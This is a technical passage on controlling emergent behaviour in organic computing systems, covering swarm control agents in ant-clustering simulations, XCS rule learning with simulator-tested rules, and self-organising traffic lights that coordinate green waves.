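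Weak emergence limits how well the supervisor can predict the system. Deriving a weakly emergent pattern takes more computation the further ahead one looks, so the observer's predictor needs a simulation that runs faster than the system. It also needs the external conditions, which nobody knows in advance for a road network or a forest. Because the Game of Life can carry out any computation, no algorithm can tell for every starting grid whether it will ever settle. For a system with the same computational power, a supervisor can't have a general test for whether a harmful pattern will ever form. The designer has to restrict the system, check each new configuration as the Augsburg group does, or watch the system and intervene.

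### Adding members that behave differently

Merkle, Middendorf and Scheidler raise nearly the opposite worry in *Organic Computing and Swarm Intelligence*. They accept that emergence can be harmful but object to controllers that send commands to the parts, because such commands restrict the autonomy that organic computing is meant to provide. They propose "swarm-controlled emergence", in which the designer adds members with slightly different rules to the swarm and leaves the normal members unchanged.

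They tested the idea on a model of how ants gather their dead into heaps. Fifty agents wander at random over a grid of 500 × 500 cells containing 2,500 items. An agent without an item picks one up with probability (0.05/(0.05 + f))², where f is the share of nearby cells that hold items. An agent carrying an item drops it on an empty cell with probability (f/(0.03 + f))². When f is 0.01, the average at the start, the probability is 0.69 for picking up and 0.06 for dropping. When f is 0.2, these become 0.04 and 0.76. Agents therefore tend to move items from sparse areas to dense ones, and after 50 million steps most items lie in a few large clusters.

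Merkle and colleagues treated this clustering as unwanted and designed three kinds of control agent to prevent it. "Reverse" agents swap the two probabilities. "Random" agents pick up every item they come across and drop it with probability 0.1 at each step. "Deterministic" agents also pick up every item, but drop it only where no other items are nearby.

The reverse agents failed. Even 5,000 of them, a hundred for every normal agent, only made the clusters more diffuse. This is probably because they drop an item soon after leaving a dense area, so a normal agent can easily return it to the cluster. The table gives results for the other two kinds of agent after 50 million steps. Lower entropy in the last column means fewer and tighter clusters.

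| Control agents added to 50 normal agents | Share of the whole swarm | Hierarchical social entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7.76 |
| 10 random | 17% | 6.91 |
| 50 random | 50% | 8.07 |
| 100 random | 67% | 13.64 |
| 30 deterministic | 38% | about 6 |
| 50 deterministic | 50% | above 14 |

Preventing the clusters took as many deterministic agents as normal ones, or twice as many random agents as normal ones. Smaller numbers could increase clustering instead. Merkle and colleagues explain that random agents loosen the clusters, so the normal agents pick up more items and small clusters dissolve faster into large ones.

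The size of this reverse effect is uncertain. The chapter gives single values without any spread between runs, and it puts the entropy without control agents at 7.76 in one place and about 7 in another, a gap almost as large as the effect. By two other measures, ten random agents slightly weakened the clustering. But Scheidler, Merkle and Middendorf (2013), in *Swarm controlled emergence for ant clustering*, again found in extensive simulations that one kind of control agent prevented clustering when there were many of them and strengthened it when there were relatively few.

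With 35 deterministic agents, the items were evenly spread after 500,000 steps, and the control seemed to work. By 20 million steps, the even spacing remained only over long distances, and small clusters had formed within it. The control had failed to prevent emergent clustering, but an engineer who stopped the test early would have approved the design.

Swarm control leaves the normal agents' rules unchanged, but so did Richter's noise, so the complaint about autonomy applies only to controllers that give orders. Swarm control still requires observation, because someone has to find out whether the swarm contains 30 control agents or 50, and notice if five of them break down.

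### Group sizes that noise upsets

In *Chorusing and Controlled Clustering for Minimal Mobile Agents*, Holland, Melhuish and Hoddell (1997) tried to control a pattern instead of preventing it. They wanted simple simulated robots to form groups of a chosen size without counting one another, and borrowed a method from crickets and frogs that call in chorus. Each agent chirps after a rest period of slightly random length, or immediately if it hears another chirp. In a group of five, each agent should chirp first about one time in five. If the target is four and an agent chirps first less than one time in four, the group is probably too large, so the agent moves away. Otherwise it moves closer.

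In "seeded" clustering, the group forms around a beacon. The researchers tested target group sizes from two to ten with 15 agents, running ten trials for each combination of method, target and noise level. Without noise in the beacon sensors, the method controlled group size well. With noise at 3 per cent of the beacon's maximum strength, the groups were too small, although a higher target still produced a larger group. At 6 per cent, the method no longer controlled group size.

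Even without much noise, one extra agent could disrupt a complete group. All the members detected that the group was too large, and most or all of them started to leave. The researchers reduced this problem by silencing departing agents and by making those far from the beacon take longer steps.

"Unseeded" clustering has no beacon, so the chirps have to guide the agents as well as measure the group. Holland and colleagues showed this working only with 0.01 per cent noise and after several changes to the rules. One change forced a departing agent to keep going for at least eight steps, which they called inelegant and theoretically unjustifiable. They judged the results reasonably successful, but in one run with a target of ten, the 15 agents formed groups of six, five and four. They were building real robots for the next tests but did not expect immediate success, because they thought real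 signals would be at least as noisy as those that had made the simulation fail.

The noise-free runs are a fair counterexample to the objection. The designers fixed the group's size but not which agents would belong to it, and the group formed through local decisions. The experiments cast doubt on how long such control lasts outside a noise-free simulation.

### Control without a controller

In *Emergent Control*, Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011) answer Dittrich's earlier question about where the controller is in a system without a controlling part. They argue that local rules can do the controlling. A "translator" turns the user's goal into rules for the parts, and nothing measures the whole system afterwards unless the user does.

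Suppose the goal is to keep the number of objects, x, at a target x_r. A feedback controller counts the objects and adds or removes some in proportion to the error, so x changes at the rate k(x_r − x), where k sets the speed of the correction. In the emergent version, new objects appear at a constant rate of k·x_r, and each existing object disappears with probability k per unit of time. The rate of change is k·x_r − k·x, the same as with the controller, but no component has to count the objects.

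Because the formula can't distinguish the two methods, Dittrich and Kreyssig simulated both on a grid of 10,000 cells. The target was 2,500 objects for the first 30 steps and 5,000 after that. Emergent control hit each target immediately and almost perfectly. Feedback control needed far fewer operations, but it took at least 20 steps to come acceptably close to the first target, kept oscillating around it, and then oscillated more strongly around the second.

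The accuracy of the emergent version is largely due to the setting k = 1, at which every object disappears at every step and the rules refill the grid at random. This takes about 5,000 operations per step at the lower target and 10,000 at the higher one, and no object lasts long enough to do any work. The feedback version was also at a disadvantage because it added objects at one edge of the grid and counted them mostly elsewhere, so each correction showed up late in the count. A gentler correction might have oscillated less. The published operation counts also leave out measurement, which only the feedback version needs. Dittrich and Kreyssig call their quantitative comparison "not convincing yet".

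The oscillation shows that a supervisor can itself add a collective pattern. In *Systems Engineering for Organic Computing*, Bellman, Landauer and Nelson (2008) name delays in communication and feedback as one source of emergence, because these delays can make a process unstable.

Dittrich and Kreyssig's second example is closer to Bedau's kind of emergence. From a population of numbers, the program repeatedly picks three at random, copies the one furthest from their average with a small random change, and replaces a randomly chosen member of the population with the copy. The numbers separate into groups, and how many groups form depends on the population's size. No formula for this relation is known, so the researchers simulated populations of different sizes and recorded the results. A user who wants a certain number of groups looks up the population size that produces it.

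Emergent control therefore needs no central measurement and has no supervisor that could fail while the system runs. Its predictability comes from the earlier simulations, so it lasts only while conditions resemble the simulated ones. If the random changes become larger than in the simulations, the number of groups may drift from the target, and nothing will correct the drift. The researchers suggest combining emergent control with feedback or with an observer/controller architecture.

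### A test for designers

A designer can test whether self-organisation still contributes anything under control by running three versions of the same system. The first has the supervisor off, the second has it on, and the third has a central controller that makes every decision for the parts, with the same sensors, the same goal and as much tuning. The degree of autonomy only counts options, so it can't replace this comparison.

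The disturbances have to be new to all three versions. A quiet day may show no difference, because what a system loses without its supervisor, as Dittrich and Kreyssig point out, is the ability to adapt. Suppose the forest network delivers these shares of its readings:

| New disturbance | Supervisor off | Supervisor on | Full central control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm destroys 30 sensors | 70% | 90% | 91% |
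| Interference blocks all commands for a day | 82% | 82% | 55% |
| Frost weakens every battery | 75% | 60% | 78% |

After the storm, the supervisor helps, but letting the sensors organize themselves adds nothing that a central controller couldn't provide. During the interference, the sensors' own rule keeps the readings moving, while the centrally controlled sensors are left with outdated routes. In the frost, the supervisor does harm, perhaps because it misclassifies the cold as relay overload and activates spare sensors, which then run down too.

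If full central control did at least as well in every row, the objection would be right in practice, because the designer could drop the self-organisation without losing anything. But such a result is only as good as the central version, and the one at the simulated crossing made only coarse decisions. Richter's flock had only the first two versions, since full central control would have required steering each chicken individually, which nobody could do.

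Someone other than the designer should choose the disturbances, after the designer has fixed all three versions. The runs should also last much longer than it takes for the supervisor's effect to appear, as the case of the 35 deterministic agents shows. Each disturbance can serve as a test only once, because frost, for example, is no longer new after the designer has adjusted the rules to cope with it.

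## Testing new control rules in simulation before use

The supervisor that mistook frost for relay overload had no rule for frost. It could look for one by trial and error, but every failed attempt would drain batteries or leave part of the forest unwatched, perhaps during a fire. Learning methods often need thousands of attempts. Richter warns that trying out bad strategies on a real system can be extremely expensive and make it fail permanently.

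Organic computing therefore divides the controller's learning between two layers. The lower layer works online, while the system runs. It recognises the situation, picks a rule that has already passed a test, and corrects the rule's value when the real result arrives. The upper layer works offline. It evolves candidate rules, tests them in a simulator and passes the best ones to the lower layer. For example, a rule that turns all four lights at a crossing green can be tested in the simulator without causing an accident.

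*Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* (Niederquell, 2018) describes a newer version of the architecture in which these layers are called reactive and reflective. The reactive layer has to respond within a short time, while the reflective layer can change the models the system uses to make decisions.

### How XCS learns

The lower layer is usually a learning classifier system, which keeps a population of if-then rules and revises their values from feedback. Organic computing mostly uses XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995. Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020) call it the most investigated system of this kind. People can often read its rules, which helps whoever is responsible for the controller.

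Each rule has a condition, an action and three main values. The prediction p is the reward expected from applying the rule, the error ε is how far this prediction is typically off, and the fitness F is the rule's accuracy compared with competing rules. Richter illustrates one cycle with six rules for situations made up of four binary digits. A # in a condition matches either digit.

1. Matching: the situation is 0011, and four rules fit it. The rules #011 and 001# recommend action 01, while #0## and #0#1 recommend action 11.
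2. Prediction: XCS averages the predictions for each action, weighted by fitness. The two rules for action 01 predict 43 and 27 and have fitness values of 99 and 3, so the average is (43 × 99 + 27 × 3)/(99 + 3) = 42.5. For action 11 it is 16.6.
3. Action choice: when XCS is exploiting what it knows, it takes the action with the highest average, here 01. When it is exploring, it picks an action at random. The standard version keeps switching between the two.
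4. Reward: the system carries out the action and receives a reward R.
5. Update: every rule that recommended the chosen action gets new values.
6. Rule discovery: from time to time, a genetic algorithm copies two of these rules, preferring fit ones, then mixes and randomly changes the copies. If no rule matches a situation, a step called covering creates new rules for it with randomly chosen actions.

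The update moves each value a fraction β of the way towards the new evidence:

ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(R − p)

F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

Here κ′ is the rule's share of the total accuracy of all the rules that recommended the action. A rule's own accuracy κ is 1 if its error ε is below a tolerance ε₀. Otherwise, it is α(ε/ε₀)^(−ν), where the constants α and ν make accuracy drop steeply.

One rule that XCS learned for the chicken flock orders noise of duration 7 and intensity 10. Its predicted reward p is 40, its prediction error ε is 4.80 and its fitness F is 0.34. The actual reward R is 40 minus 10 for each bird that dies during the noise, but never less than zero. Suppose one bird dies, so R is 30, and the learning rate β is 0.2. The error rises to 4.80 + 0.2 × (10 − 4.80) = 5.84, and the prediction drops to 40 + 0.2 × (30 − 40) = 38. If ε₀ is 5, α is 0.1 and ν is 5, the rule's accuracy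 is 0.1 × (5.84/5)^(−5) = 0.046. If one other rule recommended the same noise and has an accuracy of 1, the relative accuracy κ′ is 0.046/1.046 = 0.044, and the fitness falls to 0.34 + 0.2 × (0.044 − 0.34) = 0.28.

Because fitness depends on accuracy, a rule whose reward is always 20 is fitter than one whose reward alternates between 40 and 0. XCS can therefore keep rules for actions that are reliably bad. But the prediction is an average, so an action that earns 40 in 99 cases and causes a disaster in the hundredth still has a prediction close to 40. Anything that must never happen needs a separate check, like the one in the production cell.

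### Taking the guesswork out of the live layer

Standard XCS is risky on a live system because covering can pick a harmful action at random and the genetic algorithm adds untested rules to the population. The version of XCS that organic computing researchers developed for traffic lights removes both mechanisms from the lower layer. If no rule matches, the controller takes the rule whose condition is nearest to the situation and widens that condition until it matches. Meanwhile, the upper layer searches for a better action in the simulator and adds the result to the population when it is ready.

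Suppose the forest controller has one rule that applies when the ten busiest relays carry 40 to 50 per cent of messages and another that applies at 70 to 80 per cent. It now measures 54 per cent. This is 4 points from the first rule's range and 16 from the second's, so the controller widens the first rule to cover 40 to 54 per cent.

This is a better guess than a random action, but it can still be wrong. With several indicators, the engineer has to decide whether 4 points of traffic count as much as 4 degrees of temperature. If temperature isn't among the indicators, the nearest rule in a frost may well be the one that turns on the spare sensors and drains their batteries. Limiting how far a rule can be extended, and using a cautious default beyond that limit, would prevent some of this damage.

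### Learned controllers for the flock

Richter used XCS to learn when to disperse his simulated chickens with noise. Each rule's condition sets a range for each of the three emergence values. He first tested XCS with 90 combinations of noise duration and intensity, but with more than 39 it did not improve even over a million steps. He therefore cut the number of combinations to 15, with durations from 5 to 9 and intensities of 0 (silence), 10 and 20.

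With these 15 signals, XCS lost 23 birds in the first 1,000 steps and about 12 per 1,000 near the end of a million. The best fixed rule using the same signals lost 17 birds in the first 1,000 steps but did not improve. XCS had the lower total by step 7,500, and over the million steps it lost 12,210 birds, 31 per cent fewer than the fixed rule's 17,676.

The best fixed rule overall did better still, with 91 deaths in 10,000 steps compared with 160 for XCS. It used an intensity of 50, which XCS could not choose because its actions had been restricted to make learning feasible.

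Richter then tried to speed up learning by splitting the task among several XCS learners and, separately, by adding a simulator. He estimates that a single XCS must cover 15,000 situation-action pairs if each emergence value has ten ranges. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

| Controller | How it divides the task | Pairs to learn | Result compared with a single XCS |
|---|---|---|---|
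| Single XCS | No division | 15,000 | – |
| Split by action | One learner sets the duration, another the intensity | 8,000 | Worse at first, the same at the end |
| Split by indicator | One learner per emergence value, and the controller averages their three signals | 450 | Better from the start, nearly the same at the end |
| Hierarchy | Three learners vote on whether to make noise, and a fourth turns the votes into a signal | 180 | Faster learning and better results |
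| XCS with simulator | No division, but the simulator sets the starting predictions | 15,000 | A difference of one or two deaths per 1,000 steps |

The split by action gave disappointing results because the right duration depends on the intensity. The split by indicator worked, but averaging the learners' decisions can produce an action that none of them proposed. If two learners choose silence and the third an intensity of 20, the flock hears a noise of about 7. This is harmless here, but if a vehicle could pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging the two options would steer it into the obstacle.

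XCS also intervened more than twice as often as the fixed rule, but that count doesn't show how often it made noise. Its signals last about seven steps each and follow one another without a pause. If silent signals count as interventions, that gives about 143 per 1,000 steps, roughly the number Richter reports.

### Why the simulator hardly helped

The simulator's poor result surprised Richter because he had given it a perfect model, which no real system has. Whenever XCS met an unknown situation, the program made an exact copy of the running simulation, tried each of the 15 signals in it once, and used the number of deaths to set the new rules' starting predictions.

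He gives several explanations. The emergence values don't show how strong the victim is, so the result of a single run is little help in predicting the next case. Many of the 15 signals also led to equally few deaths, so XCS could not rank them. Finally, a starting value has less influence as real rewards come in.

In a sample of learned rules that Richter prints, the first real reward had completely replaced each rule's starting prediction. Standard XCS averages a rule's first few results equally, then switches to a fixed learning rate, β. If a rule starts with a prediction of 10 and then always earns 40, its error is 30 after the first use, then 15, 10 and 7.5. With β = 0.2, the next values are 6, 4.8, 3.84 and 3.07. All the errors in the sample fit this series exactly, and every prediction is 40. If the version with the simulator used the same update, each simulated prediction lasted only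 until the rule's first use.

The sample also shows a weakness in the reward. For the same situation, the rules predict a reward of 40 for both silence and noise of intensity 20, so XCS could not rank them. The reward counts only deaths during the current signal, but an attack often outlasts a signal. Silence at the start of an attack can therefore earn the full 40, and the death counts only against the signal active when the bird dies.

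Another of Richter's controllers suggests that this matters. It used XCS only when the emergence values passed fixed thresholds, and rewarded XCS for the time until the next alarm, minus 5 for each death. With both position thresholds at 0.1, about 81 birds died in 10,000 steps, fewer than under the best fixed rule. Richter attributes the improvement to the designer's advance knowledge of which situations are critical. But even a scattered flock usually exceeds thresholds this low, so they supply little of that knowledge. The more far-sighted reward may have contributed at least as much, but Richter introduced the thresholds and the new reward together.

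None of these experiments tests the safety argument for simulation. The simulator set starting values but rejected no rules, and XCS kept trying random signals on the live flock until the end. A test would restrict the controller to signals that had passed in simulation and compare deaths in the first few thousand steps.

### Filling gaps from neighbouring rules

A controller can also use what it already knows about similar situations. Stein, Eymüller and colleagues (2016), in *Interpolation-based classifier generation in XCSF*, worked on a relative of XCS that estimates a number instead of choosing an action. Each of its rules contains a linear function, and a new rule normally starts with random coefficients. They replaced these with a weighted average of the values fᵢ of nearby rules:

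estimate = Σ Wᵢfᵢ / Σ Wᵢ, where Wᵢ = ((r − dᵢ)/(r·dᵢ))².

Here dᵢ is the distance from the new situation to the centre of rule i's condition, and rules further away than the radius r have no weight. Suppose r is 10, one rule at distance 2 has the value 40, and another at distance 5 has the value 10. Their weights are 0.16 and 0.01, so the estimate is (0.16 × 40 + 0.01 × 10)/0.17 = 38.2.

Stein and colleagues estimate a new rule's fitness and experience (the number of times it has been used) in the same way. In the flock, this could have kept the first real reward from overwriting the simulated prediction, because XCS would no longer have treated the rule as inexperienced. They also use neighbouring rules when the genetic algorithm creates new ones. They report better overall performance on three mathematical test functions, which is encouraging but far from evidence about a live controller.

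The method assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes. This assumption fails at sharp boundaries, for example, if a relay works normally at 4 per cent battery and stops at 3 per cent.

*Interpolation-Assisted Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning* (Stein, 2019) uses the term "knowledge gaps" for situations about which a running system lacks sufficient knowledge. Stein transferred parts of the method to traffic lights and proposed that systems should look for their gaps before encountering them. For instance, the forest controller could simulate frost on quiet summer nights.

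### Adjusting network protocols

Sven Tomforde and colleagues applied the two-layer design to communication protocols, the rules devices follow to exchange messages. Engineers normally choose a protocol's settings in advance, such as how often a device announces its presence or how long it waits before asking again for a lost message. The best values depend on the surroundings. If 50 vehicles within radio range each announce themselves every second, the channel carries 50 messages a second. Announcing every five seconds cuts this to ten, but a vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second then moves 100 metres between announcements.

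In their approach, a controller on each device changes the protocol's settings but not the protocol itself. In mobile networks without fixed base stations, the controller describes a situation by the positions of neighbouring devices. It uses tested rules to choose settings, while the upper layer searches for better settings with an evolutionary algorithm and a network simulator. The group also applied the design to sensor networks, where saving energy also matters.

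Protocol settings suit this method because the controller can only choose values that the protocol accepts, and the device can keep communicating if the controller stops. Valid settings can still be harmful. For example, a device that repeats its requests too soon adds traffic to a channel already losing messages because it is full.

### When the simulator approves a bad rule

A search tends to select rules that the simulator scores too highly. Suppose 100 candidate rules would each deliver 90 per cent of readings in the real forest, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top score will be about 97.5 per cent on average, even though the winning rule is no better than the others. A larger search will tend to push the top score even further above the true value. Repeating the simulation with new random seeds doesn't help if the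 fault lies in the model, for example because it leaves out the effect of wet leaves on radio signals.

Richter relies on the lower layer to correct small errors once real rewards arrive, although the first mistakes then affect the real system. For larger errors, he recommends recalibrating the simulator by comparing its forecasts with measurements. He cites a walking robot that built a model of its own body's shape from its movements and sensor readings. When it lost a leg, it revised the model and found a new way to walk.

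Calibration works only if the measurements represent the conditions that matter. A model fitted to summer data, for example, may make wrong predictions in frost. Richter mentions active learning, in which the system selects the most informative data to collect, so it needs less. On a live network, however, collecting the most informative data may require putting the network into unusual and risky states, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

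### Slow searches and changing conditions

A search with 50 candidates over 100 generations needs 5,000 simulations. At ten seconds each, that takes almost 14 hours on one computer. Twenty computers could do it in about 42 minutes, but a storm might have passed by then. The result could still be used in the next storm, so the upper layer is more useful for situations that recur than for those that happen once.

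Conditions can also change after a rule has passed its test. If a rule's reward drops from 40 to 20 and β is 0.2, its prediction falls to about 30 after three uses and 22 after ten. If the controller doesn't use the rule, its prediction stays at 40. After a major recalibration, the upper layer should therefore retest the stored rules, starting with those whose mistakes would do the most harm.

XCS may also lose rules it will need later, because it deletes rules to make room when the population is full. Stein and colleagues note that this can erase knowledge about important but rare situations, and they cite a method by other researchers that reduces the problem by deleting rules locally.

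Another possible remedy is to store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly, which requires neither new trials nor a simulator. Stein and colleagues noted in 2020 that this had hardly been studied in XCS. Old experiences would help with rare situations, but after a lasting change the controller would keep learning outdated lessons from them.

### Neighbours that learn at the same time

The simulator also needs assumptions about how neighbouring systems behave, and those systems may be learning too. In *Self-learning Smart Cameras*, Stein, Rudolph and colleagues used XCS to control where cameras point and how far they zoom. Each camera decides locally because a large network can't find the best joint arrangement quickly.

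Suppose two cameras cover a car park and no camera covers a gate. Each camera simulates turning towards the gate while the other stays still, and the move passes in both simulations. Both cameras then turn, which leaves the car park uncovered.

Richter describes several ways to make learners cooperate. In one experiment, eight agents in a ring passed part of their rewards to their two neighbours, which helped them reach the best joint result more reliably. In another, ten learners working on copies of the same problem exchanged successful rules and learned faster. Exchanging rules is harder when the learners face different surroundings. A rule's fitness depends on the other rules in its population, so a rule that succeeds in one population may be useless in another.

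Simulating the neighbours' choices together would reveal the conflict over the gate. Two cameras with 15 settings each have only 225 combinations to check, but ten cameras have about 577 billion.

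## Traffic lights that choose and coordinate their own timings

Organic Traffic Control applies this two-layer learning to road junctions. Cities often switch their traffic lights between a few fixed plans, such as one for the morning and one for the afternoon. Prothmann (2011), in *Organic Traffic Control*, uses traffic counts from a main road in Karlsruhe to show where such timetables fail. On 27 June 2010, traffic there fell sharply while Germany played England at football in South Africa, a drop that a timetable for ordinary Sundays would not account for.

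*An organic architecture for traffic light controllers* (Rochner, Prothmann and colleagues, 2006) proposed a controller for single junctions. *Decentralised Progressive Signal Systems for Organic Traffic Control* (2008) added a way for neighbouring junctions to coordinate. *Organic traffic light control for urban road networks* (Prothmann, Branke and colleagues, 2009) presented both parts as one system. In the news report *Organic traffic lights* (2009), Prothmann called traffic lights "an ideal test case" for organic computing because the junctions are spread out and demand changes constantly.

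### One junction

Three terms describe how a set of traffic lights works:

- A phase is a period in which certain lights are green together, for example those for both directions of the main road.
- The cycle is one complete run through all the phases.
- The offset is the time between a shared reference time and the start of a chosen phase. It matters only when junctions coordinate.

Detectors in the road count the vehicles in each turning movement, such as those turning left from the north. If several movements share a light, the controller counts them together. It converts the counts from the last ten cycles into vehicles per hour, and these flows form the situation. Each XCS rule pairs a range of flows with a signal plan, which sets the length of every phase. For example, a new rule for a single lane with 500 vehicles an hour covers 440 to 560. The junction's standard controller runs the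 chosen plan for at least two cycles, and XCS then corrects the rule based on drivers' delay.

Before the controller widens a rule to fit an unfamiliar situation, it checks that the rule's plan has enough green time for the measured traffic. If no stored plan passes this check, the controller uses a default plan.

The standard controller keeps its own safety mechanisms and can run without the supervisor. In Prothmann's experiments at single junctions, the supervisor could change only the lengths of the cycle and its phases. Traffic engineers had already fixed the order of the phases, the minimum green times and the pauses that let the junction clear, so the supervisor could not turn all four lights green at the same time.

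### Estimating the delay

To rate a signal plan, the upper layer needs an estimate of the delay it would cause. Webster's formula gives the average delay in seconds for one turning movement. In the slightly simplified version that Prothmann uses, it is

d = 0.9 × [C(1 − f)² / (2(1 − M/S)) + 1800g² / (M(1 − g))].

C is the cycle time in seconds, and f is the share of the cycle in which vehicles can effectively move. M is the flow in vehicles per hour, and S is the flow that could pass if the light were always green. The movement's capacity is f × S, and g is the share of this capacity in use, M/(f × S). The first term gives the delay if vehicles arrive evenly. The second adds the delay caused by random arrivals, which make some vehicles wait for a second green.

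For a movement with 600 vehicles an hour, a 70-second cycle, 30 seconds of effective green and S = 1,800, f is 0.429, the capacity is 771 vehicles an hour and g is 0.778. The formula's two terms are 17.1 and 8.2, so d = 0.9 × 25.3 = 22.8 seconds. With five seconds less green, g rises to 0.933 and the estimated delay to 55 seconds. The true delay would probably be lower, because the formula overestimates delays when a movement is close to capacity, but the example shows how much a few seconds of green can matter.

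Delay also depends on the length of the cycle. Suppose a junction has two phases, each serving one such movement, and loses ten seconds per cycle when the lights change. Webster's rule for the best cycle time gives 60 seconds, with a delay of about 22 seconds. The delay rises to 29 seconds with a 120-second cycle, because drivers wait longer at red, and to 30 seconds with a 40-second cycle, because the junction spends a quarter of its time changing lights. A 30-second cycle leaves no spare capacity, and the formula gives an infinite delay. A cycle that is somewhat too long therefore adds less delay than one that is too short.

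The upper layer can rate plans with either this formula or a traffic simulator. The formula is fast but applies only to fixed-time plans. The simulator can handle other kinds of control, but it is slow, and its results vary with the random arrival of vehicles, so a search may pick a plan that did well only by chance. To reduce this risk, Prothmann tested running longer simulations for the final candidates. He compared several methods, running 50 searches with each and limiting each search to 400 simulated hours. When every simulation lasted 45 minutes, a quarter of the searches ended with plans that caused delays of 24.4 seconds or more. When he extended the simulations to three hours for the final candidates only, the threshold for the worst quarter fell to 21.3 seconds.

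### Two junctions in Hamburg

Prothmann tested the controller on simulations of two real junctions in Hamburg, one with three arms and a busier one with four. The simulated traffic followed a census of cars and lorries, recorded in 15-minute intervals from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. on an ordinary workday. He compared the controller with the city's own signal plans, which change at noon.

Each test consisted of ten sets of three consecutive days, and the controller began each set without any rules. The table shows how much the controller reduced average delay compared with the city's plans, and how many searches the upper layer needed.

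| Junction and rating method | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Searches on day 1 | Searches on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three arms, Webster's formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 85 | 38 |
| Three arms, simulator | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% | 131 | 29 |
| Four arms, Webster's formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% | 99 | 59 |
| Four arms, simulator | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% | 145 | 33 |

Most of the improvement came on the first day. The later days show that the controller could reuse its rules on similar days, but they do not show how it would handle a football match or a closed road.

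The same program served as the upper layer's simulator and stood in for the real junction, which is an obvious concern. Prothmann gave the two copies different random seeds and let the controller use only data that real detectors could supply. The results with Webster's formula are more reassuring, because they are nearly as good and that version found its plans without the simulator.

A bigger problem is that the baseline may be too weak. At the real four-arm junction, some lights adjust their green times to the traffic. Prothmann did not have the software to simulate this, so he gave those lights their longest green in every cycle. He expected this to matter little because it affected at most four groups of lights, but it may have made the city's plans look worse than they are. The three-arm junction runs on fixed times, so its reduction of 14 to 17 per cent is more trustworthy.

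Even there, the controller may have done better because it adapted to the traffic, or because its search found better timings than the city's engineers had. To separate these causes, one could run the same search once on the census data to produce five or six fixed plans for different times of day, and use those as the baseline. The city may also have chosen its timings to suit neighbouring junctions, a benefit that a test of a single junction can't measure.

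At the start of the morning peak, the controller did slightly worse than the city's plan at the four-arm junction. Traffic was rising quickly, and an average over ten cycles (15 minutes with a 90-second cycle) lagged behind it. A shorter average would react sooner but would also respond to random fluctuations. In *Using a Neural Network for Forecasting in an Organic Traffic Control Management*, Sommer, Tomforde and Hähner instead added traffic forecasts so that the system could choose a plan for the traffic about to arrive.

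### Green waves without a central planner

In a green wave, the lights along a road turn green one after another so that vehicles can pass through without stopping. The junctions in Organic Traffic Control set up a green wave in three steps, using only messages between neighbours.

1. They find partners. Each junction identifies its busiest turning movement and sends a request to the neighbour from which that traffic comes. The neighbour accepts if its own busiest movement leads to the junction that sent the request. Junctions left without a partner try again with their second-busiest movement.
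2. They agree on a common cycle, since otherwise the lights would drift apart. The first junction sends the cycle time that would suit it best on its own. Each of the others passes on either the value it received or its own, whichever is longer. If three junctions would choose 60, 80 and 70 seconds, all three end up with 80. The last junction sends the result back along the line, and the others stretch their phases in proportion.
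3. They set their offsets. Each junction adds the travel time from the previous junction to that junction's offset, and subtracts the time it needs to clear its own queue. If the second junction is 300 metres from the first and vehicles travel at 15 metres a second, the journey takes 20 seconds. With a queue that takes 5 seconds to clear, the offset is 15 seconds. If the next stretch takes 30 seconds and the queue is the same, the third junction's offset is 15 + 30 − 5 = 40 seconds.

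The junctions choose the longest cycle because too short a cycle could leave the busiest junction without enough capacity. They regularly check whether the wave still suits the traffic. They keep it when the changes are small, because every adjustment briefly disrupts the coordination. If the busiest movement changes, they look for new partners.

Prothmann tested the method on an invented grid of six junctions, in ten runs of four simulated hours each. Most of the traffic on the two long roads went east for the first two hours and west for the last two. Compared with junctions that had the same learning controllers but did not coordinate, green waves reduced the number of stops by 9.3 per cent but did not change the average travel time.

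This is because junctions that would do better with a shorter cycle have to use the longer common cycle, and the extra waiting cancels out the time that drivers save by stopping less often. Traffic travelling in the direction of a wave had fewer stops and shorter journeys, but traffic in the opposite direction had more stops and longer journeys. Just after the main direction of traffic reversed, travel times across the network rose until the junctions had set up new waves.

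Fuel consumption fell by 6.1 per cent and nitrogen oxide emissions by 7.1 per cent, although the fuel model used data for cars built in 1994. A city that wants cleaner air might accept these results, but one that wants shorter journeys has no reason to. For this reason, *Green Wave Traffic Optimization* (Warberg, Larsen and Jørgensen, 2008) treats signal timing as a problem with several competing objectives.

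The grid test also lacks an important baseline, a timetable with one set of green waves for each direction. If traffic reverses at about the same time every day, such a timetable might do just as well, and it would avoid the delay in detecting the change. The decentralised method should be most useful when the main direction changes unexpectedly.

### Adding a regional manager

Giving priority to the busiest movement can be a poor choice for the network as a whole. For example, a grid might have two eastbound roads, each passing three junctions, and three southbound roads, each passing two. If each eastbound road carries 450 vehicles an hour, the middle southbound road carries 500, and the other two carry 200 each, then each direction carries 900 in total.

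The two middle junctions have their largest flow going south, so they form a southbound wave. This interrupts both eastbound roads, and the remaining junctions form southbound waves too. Vehicles reach the first junction of a wave at random times, so the wave can save them stops only from the second junction onwards. The southbound waves save at most one stop per vehicle, or 900 an hour, whereas eastbound waves could have saved two, or 1,800 an hour.

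Prothmann's regional manager can avoid this mistake because it collects flow data from all the junctions. It starts with the busiest turning movements and connects them to the movements before and after them to form possible streams. It then estimates how many vehicles would benefit from coordinating each stream, and chooses the best combination of streams that don't conflict. The manager takes over only the choice of partners, and the junctions still agree on the cycle and offsets among themselves.

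The local method should do as well as the manager on a single main road, or wherever coordinating the busiest stream also saves the most stops. It needs only short communication links and has no central computer that could fail. The manager is worth adding in a grid where coordinating one busy stream prevents the coordination of several others that would together save more stops. If the manager failed, the junctions could return to their existing local method of choosing partners.

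Neither method has data on where individual drivers are going. In one of Prothmann's examples, about 500 vehicles an hour go straight ahead at each of two neighbouring junctions, but only 30 of these vehicles go straight ahead at both. Most of those from the first junction turn off at the second, while others join the road between the two. A green wave for what looks like one large stream would therefore help very few drivers. The manager adds up the same turning counts, so it can make this mistake too.

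### Guiding drivers and detecting incidents

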